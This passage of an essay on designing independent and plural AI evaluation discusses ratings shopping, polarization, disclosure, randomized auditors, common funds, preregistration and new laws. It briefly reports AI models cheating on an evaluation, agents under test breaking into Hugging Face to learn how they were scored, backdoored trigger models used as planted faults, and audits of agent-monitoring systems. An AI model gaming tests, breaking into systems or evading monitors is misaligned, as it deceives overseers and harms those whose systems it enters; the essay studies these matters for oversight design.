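Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them, so credit ratings offer a long record of what happens when those being evaluated can shop for an evaluator. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) argue that shopping matters little for simple assets, because honest agencies will give them nearly the same rating. Ratings of complex assets vary more, so an issuer gains more by choosing among them. By that reasoning, an AI developer would gain little by shopping for a score on arithmetic problems but a lot by shopping for a judgment on whether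 its model is safe.

More competition among evaluators doesn't necessarily improve their evaluations. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained business, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

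John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang (2013) looked for ratings shopping in the market for collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of debts) before the financial crisis. They found that securities with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with only one, the opposite of what should have happened if issuers had simply been picking the kindest agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* concludes that the agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This is worse for pluralism than shopping, because a second opinion is of little use if both evaluators have relaxed their standards to keep the customer.

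The comparison with rating agencies has limits. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, so it has less reason than a rating agency to please the companies it assesses, though it still needs access to their models. Once a model is on sale, any lab can test it without an invitation and publish the failures it finds. Shopping for a favorable evaluator is therefore most dangerous before release, when the developer decides who can see the model.

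### When people trust only their own side

Several honest labs with public results will still do little good if people ignore the ones they disagree with. Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall (2018) explored this in *Scientific Polarization*, using another variant of Zollman's model. Their researchers want the truth and share all their data, but each trusts a colleague less the further apart their beliefs are. In one version, a researcher who hears of a result becomes confident that it is real to the degree

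1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P)

Here P is how likely she thought the result was beforehand, d is the distance between her belief and her colleague's, and m is how strongly disagreement makes her distrust people.

Suppose m is 2, P is 0.5, and a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If a colleague who puts the chance at 40% reports a worrying result, d is 0.2 and the researcher's confidence in the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. If the same result comes from someone who puts the chance at 90%, m × d is 1.4, which the formula caps at 1. Her confidence then stays at 50%, so the report doesn't change her mind.

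Communities in this model often split into two lasting camps. One camp becomes almost certain of the truth, while the other holds beliefs too different from the first camp's to learn from it. Like Zollman's doctors, the second camp also stops testing the option it has rejected. Something similar could happen if labs that fear a hazard keep testing for it, while labs that don't fear it neither run the tests nor believe the other labs' results.

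In the model, people distrust one another only because they disagree about the fact in question. Public commitments could make this distrust worse by letting people decide whom to distrust before anyone has reported a result. But O'Connor and Weatherall assume the distrust and study its consequences, so their model doesn't show how common it is. Some of the distrust may also be sensible, since a colleague who seems badly wrong about one thing may well be careless about others.

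An interested party can also mislead people who have no such distrust. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled a strategy the tobacco industry used. In the model, honest scientists run studies, some of which point the wrong way by chance, and a propagandist passes only those on to policymakers. The policymakers reason correctly from everything they hear, yet they can become confident of a falsehood even while the scientists agree on the truth.

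For example, suppose that ten independent labs test a dangerous model, each using the test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. On average, eight will flag it and two will clear it. A minister who starts at 50% and sees all ten reports should become more than 99.9% sure that the model is dangerous. If a lobbyist shows her only the two that cleared it, she should conclude that the chance is about 6%, even though both reports are honest and her reasoning from them is correct.

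Many small studies give a propagandist more stray results to choose from than a few large ones do, which counts in favour of a large public evaluator. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists can do similar damage by trying to be fair. If eight labs support a conclusion and two oppose it, a reporter who gives one lab from each side equal space makes the labs look evenly split. A pluralist could reply that the minister went wrong because she saw too few labs, and that she would have been right if somebody had told her there were ten.

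### The funders of Anthropic's election partners

A dispute in May 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell reasonable caution from partisanship. Three outside groups had given Anthropic feedback on its election safeguards. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Lucas (2026) objected that the groups had received significant money from left-leaning organisations.

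The article's strongest case is against the Collective Intelligence Project. Its donors include the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, and its advisory council includes a former director of the campaign group MoveOn and a finance official of the Democratic National Committee. The project didn't respond to Lucas's questions. The second partner, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a centre-right think tank. Lucas lists a $1.7 million grant to it from the Packard Foundation and $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main donor, but also notes that two conservative foundations each gave it more than $300,000 a year. The think tank's president replied that no funder supplies more than 10% of its revenue and that disputes over AI policy don't follow party lines.

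The complaint hardly applies to the third partner, the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University. The only grants Lucas lists for it came from FIRE, which he calls libertarian-leaning, and the free-market Atlas Network. Anthropic replied that it works with institutions from across the political spectrum and that both its own tests and outside tests consistently show Claude to be balanced.

Discounting a source fairly means asking how often it would report a result if that result were false. Suppose one lab uses the test above, so its warnings are four times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. A second lab leans towards alarm and flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. Its warnings deserve less weight, because they are only about 2.4 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. But a reader should ignore them completely only if she believes the lab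 flags safe models as often as dangerous ones. She should also give the second lab's all-clears more weight than the first lab's, because they are 12 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (60% against 5%), compared with four times for the first lab.

By this standard, some of what Lucas reports is useful. He says that the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation bought shares in Anthropic in 2024. That gives two of the Collective Intelligence Project's donors a financial interest in the company it was advising, which should concern readers of any party. The advisers' politics are a reason to check whether the group's feedback favoured one side. But Lucas doesn't identify any feedback that did, or show that Claude treats voters unequally as a result. A reader who rejects the safeguards because of the donor list is judging them by their source.

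She might also discard evidence that supports her own side. The Future of Free Speech told Lucas that its 2024 report had found chatbots more likely to refuse requests for right-of-centre answers than for left-of-centre ones. Its 2025 report found fewer refusals overall.

The same distinction applies to the argument over immigration research. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that Borjas's earlier work contains a pattern of errors. If so, that is a fair reason to check his new paper more carefully. But Smith also treats the alleged coding error as established, although Borjas and Breznau deny it. To judge who is right, readers need to check how the study coded the four teams rather than rely on Borjas's reputation.

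### Can declaring a bias make things worse?

Readers can discount a lab's results to account for its values only if they know how large the discount should be. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested how well people do this. Participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could look more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers were paid more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Only some of the participants whose advisers were paid more for high estimates learned about the conflict of interest.

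| | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Estimators discounted the suggestion more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough, because disclosure also led the advisers to exaggerate more. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once people had been warned, or they may have raised their suggestions to offset the discount they expected. Either way, disclosure left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off.

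A value-committed lab could fall into the same habit. If it has announced that it fears bioterrorism above all, it might feel freer to count borderline answers as dangerous, since readers know its concern. But they still wouldn't know how many borderline answers it counted.

The experiment should not be applied too directly to a plural system. Its estimators had no second adviser to consult, whereas pluralism is meant to provide one. The advisers also couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so when they had to disclose it. That is encouraging for financial conflicts but less helpful for moral commitments, because a lab can turn down a grant much more easily than its members can give up their religion.

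The philosopher Rune Nyrup (2022) describes another problem in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, which is that some value judgements are hard to make transparent. He distinguishes revealing value judgements after the fact from making them visible in advance. Revealing them afterwards works fairly well for judgements about how to formulate a problem. For example, a lab can write down that it decided to measure refusals, and readers can object. It works less well for judgements about inductive risk. Specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated goal in a way nobody intended, is a serious problem even for transparency in advance.

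Evaluators face such gaming too, as METR did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A lab could publish a long and sincere statement of its values that doesn't cover this kind of cheating, because nobody can anticipate every trick. Readers learned more from METR's three estimates than they would have from a statement of its ethics. Dung, who favours disclosure, also wants critics from outside the field, including members of the public, to scrutinise alignment research.

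### Does pluralism mean that anything goes?

If every lab may work from its own values, a critic could conclude that each lab's results are true only for people who share its values. A Christian lab would have Christian findings and a libertarian lab libertarian ones, and nobody could say that either was wrong. The failures above make this charge of relativism more pressing. If AI analysts can defend opposite answers from the same data, and each audience trusts only its own analysts, each lab's findings start to look true only for its own audience.

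Labs can disagree about what matters while accepting the same standards of evidence. A libertarian can reject Gloo's view of what makes a good answer about forgiveness and still check whether the judges applied the rubric consistently. If Gloo's researchers had added up the scores wrongly, the total would be wrong regardless of their faith, and they would presumably want to know.

The immigration studies support this reply more than one might expect. When the organisers couldn't reproduce some teams' results because of mistakes in the code, those teams fixed the mistakes. Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced every number they went on to criticise, and their opponents answered with arguments about the coding of four teams. Neither side suggested that the effect was real for conservatives but not for liberals.

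But shared standards settle only some disputes. The teams in the original study could revise their models after seeing what the others had found, but none did. They had little reason to, since they would be co-authors anyway, but their decision not to suggests that showing labs one another's results won't be enough to change their minds. The two sides in the later dispute can't agree on whether they are arguing about an error or a reasonable choice. Where the evidence allows several defensible analyses, "we don't know yet" is a better answer than "each side has its own truth", because it leaves open the possibility that one side is wrong.

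Pluralists don't have to think every lab's values are good. This helps answer a second form of the charge, that if they welcome a Christian lab and a free-speech lab, they must also welcome one that admires dictators. Such a lab might well reverse Hall's ranking, but its count of how often each model complied would be correct or incorrect by the same standard as his. Whether the lab deserves public money is a moral and political question, and a pluralist can answer no without denying that it counted correctly.

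## Which institutions could make rival evaluators correct one another?

Evaluation labs can share standards of evidence and still have no reason to apply them to one another's work, or to their own. A lab that needs a developer's next contract has a reason not to search too hard for problems, and a lab whose supporters like its results has little reason to answer its critics. Institutions can change these incentives by changing who hires evaluators, what they must publish and who can overrule them. The best evidence that this can work comes from a study of factory pollution in India.

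### Random auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit an annual pollution audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The other rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

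Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
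3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

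Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems. The same firms told the truth more often when lying no longer helped them get business, so the new system didn't work just by finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody re-measures the pollution, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, however often someone checks their work. And if the fee is less than an honest audit costs, an auditor can't do the job honestly.

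### What would carry over to AI?

The old system in Gujarat already had certificates, rotation and penalties, but more than a quarter of its audits were still false. A register of qualified AI evaluators may therefore not be enough while developers still choose and pay them.

Central payment would make less difference to a group like METR, which already refuses payment for its risk assessments but still depends on developers for access. A factory in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The threat didn't always work, since about 30% of the factories in the study submitted nothing in a given year, though some of those had closed or weren't eligible. But most AI developers have faced no comparable penalty for refusing an evaluator access.

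Back-checks would work for some AI tests. Just as a second team can remeasure the sulphur dioxide in a chimney, it can rerun a fifth of an evaluator's programming tasks on the same version of a model. A judgement that an answer is harmful is harder to back-check. If a secular referee graded Gloo's work and paid it for matching the referee's marks, Gloo could earn the most by giving up the Christian rubric that makes its evaluation worth having. A fairer check would test whether Gloo's judges had applied that rubric correctly.

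Referees could also give evaluators tests whose answers the referees already know. Forensic laboratories sometimes mix simulated cases with real ones so that staff don't know when they are being tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing the same with AI evaluators. Referees would need models with known faults, which researchers can make. For example, Hubinger and colleagues, in an experiment Dung describes, trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

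Suppose a referee sends a lab 20 models with planted faults and 20 without. If the lab finds 14 of the faulty models and raises two false alarms, its estimated miss rate is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The referee could also look for shared blind spots by sending the same models to three labs with that miss rate. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only about one faulty model in 37. If they all missed the same four out of 20, they would almost certainly share a weakness. These results would be only a guide to how well the labs find natural faults, because planted ones may be easier or harder to find.

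Gujarat's auditors also had an advantage that no payment scheme can give AI evaluators. The law had already set the pollution limits, so the auditors had to measure the pollution but not decide how much was too much.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that leading developers each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their investment in general-purpose AI to a shared fund. A company that invested $20 billion would pay $10 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. After a set period, assessors would have to switch to assessing another company.

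A fund could reduce evaluator shopping. In the earlier example, a developer that could try five evaluators had a 67% chance of getting a pass for an unsafe model. If the fund picks one of the five at random, the chance falls to 20%. If it picks two and publishes both reports, the chance that both pass the model is 4%.

Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry association, and don't propose requiring companies to contribute. A company that disliked its first report could presumably stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board. Meta put $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, but the Board still relies on Meta to top it up. Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory, as American law does with the fees that support the regulator of company auditors. They would also keep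 developers and evaluators out of the fund's management, and set aside a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

All four of these authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which may benefit if the law creates more work for independent evaluators. Charitable money can also pay for a lot of evaluation. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But donors can lose interest, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

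Like the drug companies that paid for faster heart trials, a fund could fill the field with lenient labs just by choosing whom to pay. Choosing at random from all qualified labs would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to decide which labs qualified. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to set minimum requirements, including approved testing methods. If it approved only one method for each hazard, the field would again depend on a single toolset, and every qualified lab would have the same blind spots. Letting labs use any method they can support with good evidence would be safer. Kalkar and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect each evaluator to justify its choice of method.

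It isn't clear whether a value-committed lab would qualify. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to be neutral, by which they mean that evaluators can have values but can't let them decide the findings in advance. By that definition, a Christian lab could qualify if it would publish a high score for a secular-sounding model as readily as a low one. But Kalkar and colleagues admit that more research is needed on how to detect ideological conflicts of interest. Until then, an official who disliked a lab's religion or politics could easily use the neutrality requirement to exclude it.

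### Writing down the plan first

Random assignment and fair pay don't stop an evaluator from trying six harnesses and reporting only the most alarming result. One remedy is to have her publish her plan before she runs the test. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. In the first three, evaluators set their goals, choose and justify a method, decide how to analyse the data, and file the plan in a public archive that records the date. They then collect the data, analyse them and write a report that explains every departure from the plan.

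Carro and colleagues show how the protocol would apply to six cases, including a choice between two face-recognition systems. The examples show that evaluators can follow it, but not that it makes their results more accurate. Schwartz and colleagues say that pre-registration and other reforms in the social sciences have brought "varying levels of improvement".

A rigid plan could also stop evaluators from following up on unexpected findings. An evaluator who finds a model cheating in a way her plan didn't anticipate should still investigate. Kalkar and colleagues would let her, as long as her report separates the tests she planned from those she added later. The lab still chooses its own definitions and thresholds, but a critic can see that it chose them before it knew which model would do well.

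Plans filed in advance also reveal missing reports. If a register had listed all ten evaluations in the earlier example when they began, the minister who saw only two reports would have known to ask for the rest.

Publishing every report in full could expose trade secrets or dangerous information. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and an oversight body, while the public gets a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Every evaluation would produce such a statement, so a developer couldn't hide a failure. The evaluator could also conclude that she lacked enough evidence, which would stop a developer from passing by withholding information. If the developer objected to a request for access, an arbitrator would decide.

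The short statement would need enough detail for a rival to criticise it. According to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should state which risks or opportunities they are testing for, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the test suits its purpose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a similar standard for developers' own reports on chemical and biological risks. Developers would disclose what each test contained, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. The last item is especially useful to critics, because two companies can get the same score and draw different conclusions about whether to release a model.

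### What should evaluators keep from developers?

Evaluators need some secrecy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators and developers each want information that the other wants to protect. An evaluator may need to see a model's training data to tell whether the model worked out an answer or had already seen it, but the developer has commercial and legal reasons to keep the data private. The evaluator wants to keep her questions secret, but if she sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them and train on them. Bucknall and colleagues give this risk as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, not the fully secret one.

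They find that existing arrangements do little to protect evaluators' privacy, and they explore cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides. They also warn that a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. Factory operators in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. An AI developer could similarly submit an unusually cautious version. A verifiable identification number for each version would make this harder and needn't reveal anything about how the model works.

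Several evaluators have tried to deal with pressure from developers by agreeing on common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has a standard called AEF-1. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard requires that evaluators have enough access, time and computing power, and that they control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. At a minimum, they should be able to ask the model whatever they like.

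SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for a version of the model without safety filters and stating in its public report if its access wasn't good enough. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove findings for being unfavourable. Under additional rules of its own, SecureBio keeps a holdout set, as Epoch did for FrontierMath, but shares no part of it with anyone. It regularly checks whether models do worse on this set than on the other tasks. For other private tests, it gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tell which tasks to work on.

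These rules address many of the complaints about developers' control. But some companies pay SecureBio's costs, and the public has to trust SecureBio's own claim that it follows the rules. An outside inspector could check whether it does. AEF-1 also protects an evaluator's freedom to choose her methods, so it leaves the value judgements in those methods to her.

Keeping test questions secret prevents rival evaluators from finding mistakes in them. Engineers discovered the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. One solution is to show the questions in confidence to another lab while hiding them from developers, but the questions could then leak from that lab too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

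### Two outside accounts of one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports the next month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR suggested in its report that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

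Explaining why the agents did something takes more interpretation than counting how many took part, so a second outside reading is especially useful. If METR and Redwood reach the same explanation separately, readers have less need to trust OpenAI's account, and if they don't, other researchers know which records to examine. But two groups that rely on the same company's records will both miss whatever those records leave out. METR and Redwood also work together. In October 2026, METR reported that an employee from each group had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

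### Can opponents design a test together?

Rivals can start correcting one another before their reports are finished. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral referee, and say beforehand what they expect it to show. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* After reading a description of a woman, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether people still make this mistake when asked how many out of 100 such women are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, and Mellers refereed. The two men still interpreted the results differently at the end, but they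 had agreed on the experiments.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the method on a much larger question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

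The participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. This suggests that better evaluations are unlikely to bring the two camps together soon, because most of their disagreement is about things that no near-term test of a model can settle.

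Adversarial collaboration may work better on narrower questions. Hall, who tests whether models will help authoritarians, could work with someone who thinks companies shouldn't overrule elected governments. They could sort his 138 requests into those they both consider authoritarian, those they both consider legitimate and those they disagree about, then add more legitimate requests and report a separate score for each group. They could do this without agreeing about politics, but they would have to want to work together, and a lab that benefits from the dispute may not want to. A common fund could encourage such work by paying for joint studies from its reserve.

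### What have governments done so far?

American governments have recently started to regulate evaluators as well as developers. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws and bills. The Associated Press (2026) describes a voluntary agreement between the White House and technology companies (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

| Measure | Latest status | What it does |
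|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved evaluators. Companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Became law in July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. |
| California's SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Lets evaluators earn an official designation, but doesn't require any developer to use them. |
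| California's AB 1405 | Passed in September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Would require very large developers to have assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Commits companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but isn't legally binding. |

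Illinois's law is the only measure in force here that compels developers to accept an audit. It requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but it doesn't specify which authority decides who qualifies. If developers can choose their own auditors, they can still look for a lenient one. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't require an audit of whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

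California's register will let buyers look up an auditor, but it doesn't change who pays the auditor. Gujarat shows how little a certificate can achieve by itself. Connecticut's pilot gives companies a reason to volunteer, since passing may help them in court, but that also gives them more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

The federal bill would give the job of licensing evaluators to the Department of Commerce, which had a commercial interest in the DeepSeek evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would consider putting the licensing body outside government to protect it from political changes. The White House accord relies on the companies' goodwill, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that it will devalue independent verification.

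Government institutes can also test models, and institutes from different countries could check one another. NAAIMES, a network of these institutes, lists ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. China, the government most likely to challenge the American findings about DeepSeek, is not a member.

The ten member institutes may not make ten independent judgements either. Adan and colleagues found that in each of the institutes' three published joint tests, those that led the test also ran the models. Singapore and Britain led a 2025 test of AI agents, while Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. No published record shows Kenya running a model in any of the three tests. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. But if the leading institutes choose what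 counts as harm and which automated grader to use, the others can contribute a great deal without being able to check those choices. The institutes would correct one another better if a different member reran part of each test with its own grader.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice, and that tensions soon arose over what evaluators may publish.

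Working inside a company can reveal things that outsiders would miss. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The later test at OpenAI also found several. Someone who could only send questions to a finished model would have had little chance of finding them.

But the developer decides which evaluators to admit, how long they stay and often what they can publish. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that evaluators and developers already share social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, which could produce a "monoculture". Embedding would give evaluators better evidence, but it would make this problem worse, because evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may come to share their assumptions.

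The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods and supplying missing expertise. All three can help a developer carry out its own safety plan. A developer has less reason to invite in a rival evaluator who might question whether the plan covers the right harms. A common fund could assign embedded evaluators at random and guarantee their right to publish. This would keep most of the benefit of access while giving the developer less control.

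### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Even better-paid and better-informed evaluators can't discover by experiment how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one danger. Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers should decide which systems need independent verification, and that evaluators shouldn't decide which risks justify government action. They describe a draft bill from the developer Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Someone has to choose those thresholds, and a company that the law would restrict has an obvious interest in the choice.

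A citizens' panel could help choose the thresholds for warning that a model is dangerous. It would work like a deliberative poll, except that the members would make a recommendation. For example, the panel could hear how often a test misses dangerous models and how often it raises false alarms, and each member could then say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the median answer was four times as bad, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and a model with a 31% chance of being dangerous would get a warning. If it was twice as bad, the threshold would be 33% and the same model wouldn't get one.

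A panel is one way to provide the public scrutiny that Dung recommends. Schwartz and colleagues describe a scale of public involvement that runs from informing people to giving them power. A panel whose advice a regulator can ignore without explanation is near the bottom of that scale. The panel has real influence if the regulator must either adopt the panel's threshold or give public reasons for refusing.

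Whoever wrote the panel's briefings could steer it. Rival labs would be useful here, because a lab that fears bioterrorism and one that thinks the fear is exaggerated could each write part of the briefing and question the other in front of the panel. A majority might also ignore a burden that falls on a few people, such as biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses. Publishing the full spread of answers would at least show lawmakers that a minority disagreed. Deliberative polls change people's opinions, but that doesn't prove the new opinions are wiser.

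### Which design addresses which failure?

| Design | Main failure it addresses | Evidence | Who still makes the value choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay and back-checks | Evaluators who please their clients | A randomised experiment, but on factories | Whoever sets the standard |
| Common fund | Shopping and dependence on one developer | Comparisons with other industries | The fund, when it decides which labs qualify |
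| Planted faults | Blind spots that labs share | Similar checks in forensic science | The referee, who decides what counts as a fault |
| Plans and results on a public register | Selective reporting | Mixed results in the social sciences | The lab, before it sees the results |
| Private test questions | Developers who train on the test | Known leaks of test questions | The lab |
| AEF-1 | Developers' control over methods and reports | Evaluators' accounts of their own practice | The lab |
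| Adversarial collaboration | Camps that ignore each other's work | Small studies in which few people changed their minds | Both sides together |
| Compulsory audits | Developers who refuse access | None yet from Illinois, where audits start in 2028 | Lawmakers and auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Too little information | New vulnerabilities found in three-week visits | Mostly the developer, which sets the terms |
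| Citizens' panels | Experts or companies deciding what risks the public should bear | Deliberative polls on other subjects | The panel and whoever briefs it |
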